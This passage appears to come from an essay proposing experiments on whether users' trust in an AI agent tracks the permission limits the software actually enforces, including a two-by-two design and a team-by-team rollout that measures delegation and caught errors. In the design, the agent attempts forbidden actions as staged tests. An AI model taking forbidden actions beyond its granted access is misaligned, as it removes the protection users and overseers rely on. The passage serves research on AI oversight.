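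A cleaner experiment would keep the task, the number of options and the amount of text the same, and vary only how much one permission covers. It should also separate what users believe about a limit from what the software enforces. With test accounts and harmless files, a researcher could assign people at random to four groups:

| | The software enforces a narrow limit | The software enforces only a broad limit |
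|---|---|---|
| **The screen describes a narrow limit** | High trust is warranted | High trust is misplaced |
| **The screen describes a broad limit** | Low trust is excessive caution | Low trust is warranted |

The agent would then attempt the same few forbidden actions in every group. If people's trust depended only on the description on the screen, that trust would not be evidence that they were protected. If people with weaker enforcement noticed the failures and trusted the agent less, their trust would reflect the actual protection, at least for failures they could see. The researcher would need to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

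A company can't ethically mislead employees about their protection, but it can introduce narrower permissions one team at a time and record for each team how many tasks people give the agent, how often they widen its access, and how many planted errors they catch in its drafts. If the account manager's team began to delegate more enquiries but caught fewer wrong prices, the company would know that the new limits had made people more willing to use the agent and less careful about checking its work.
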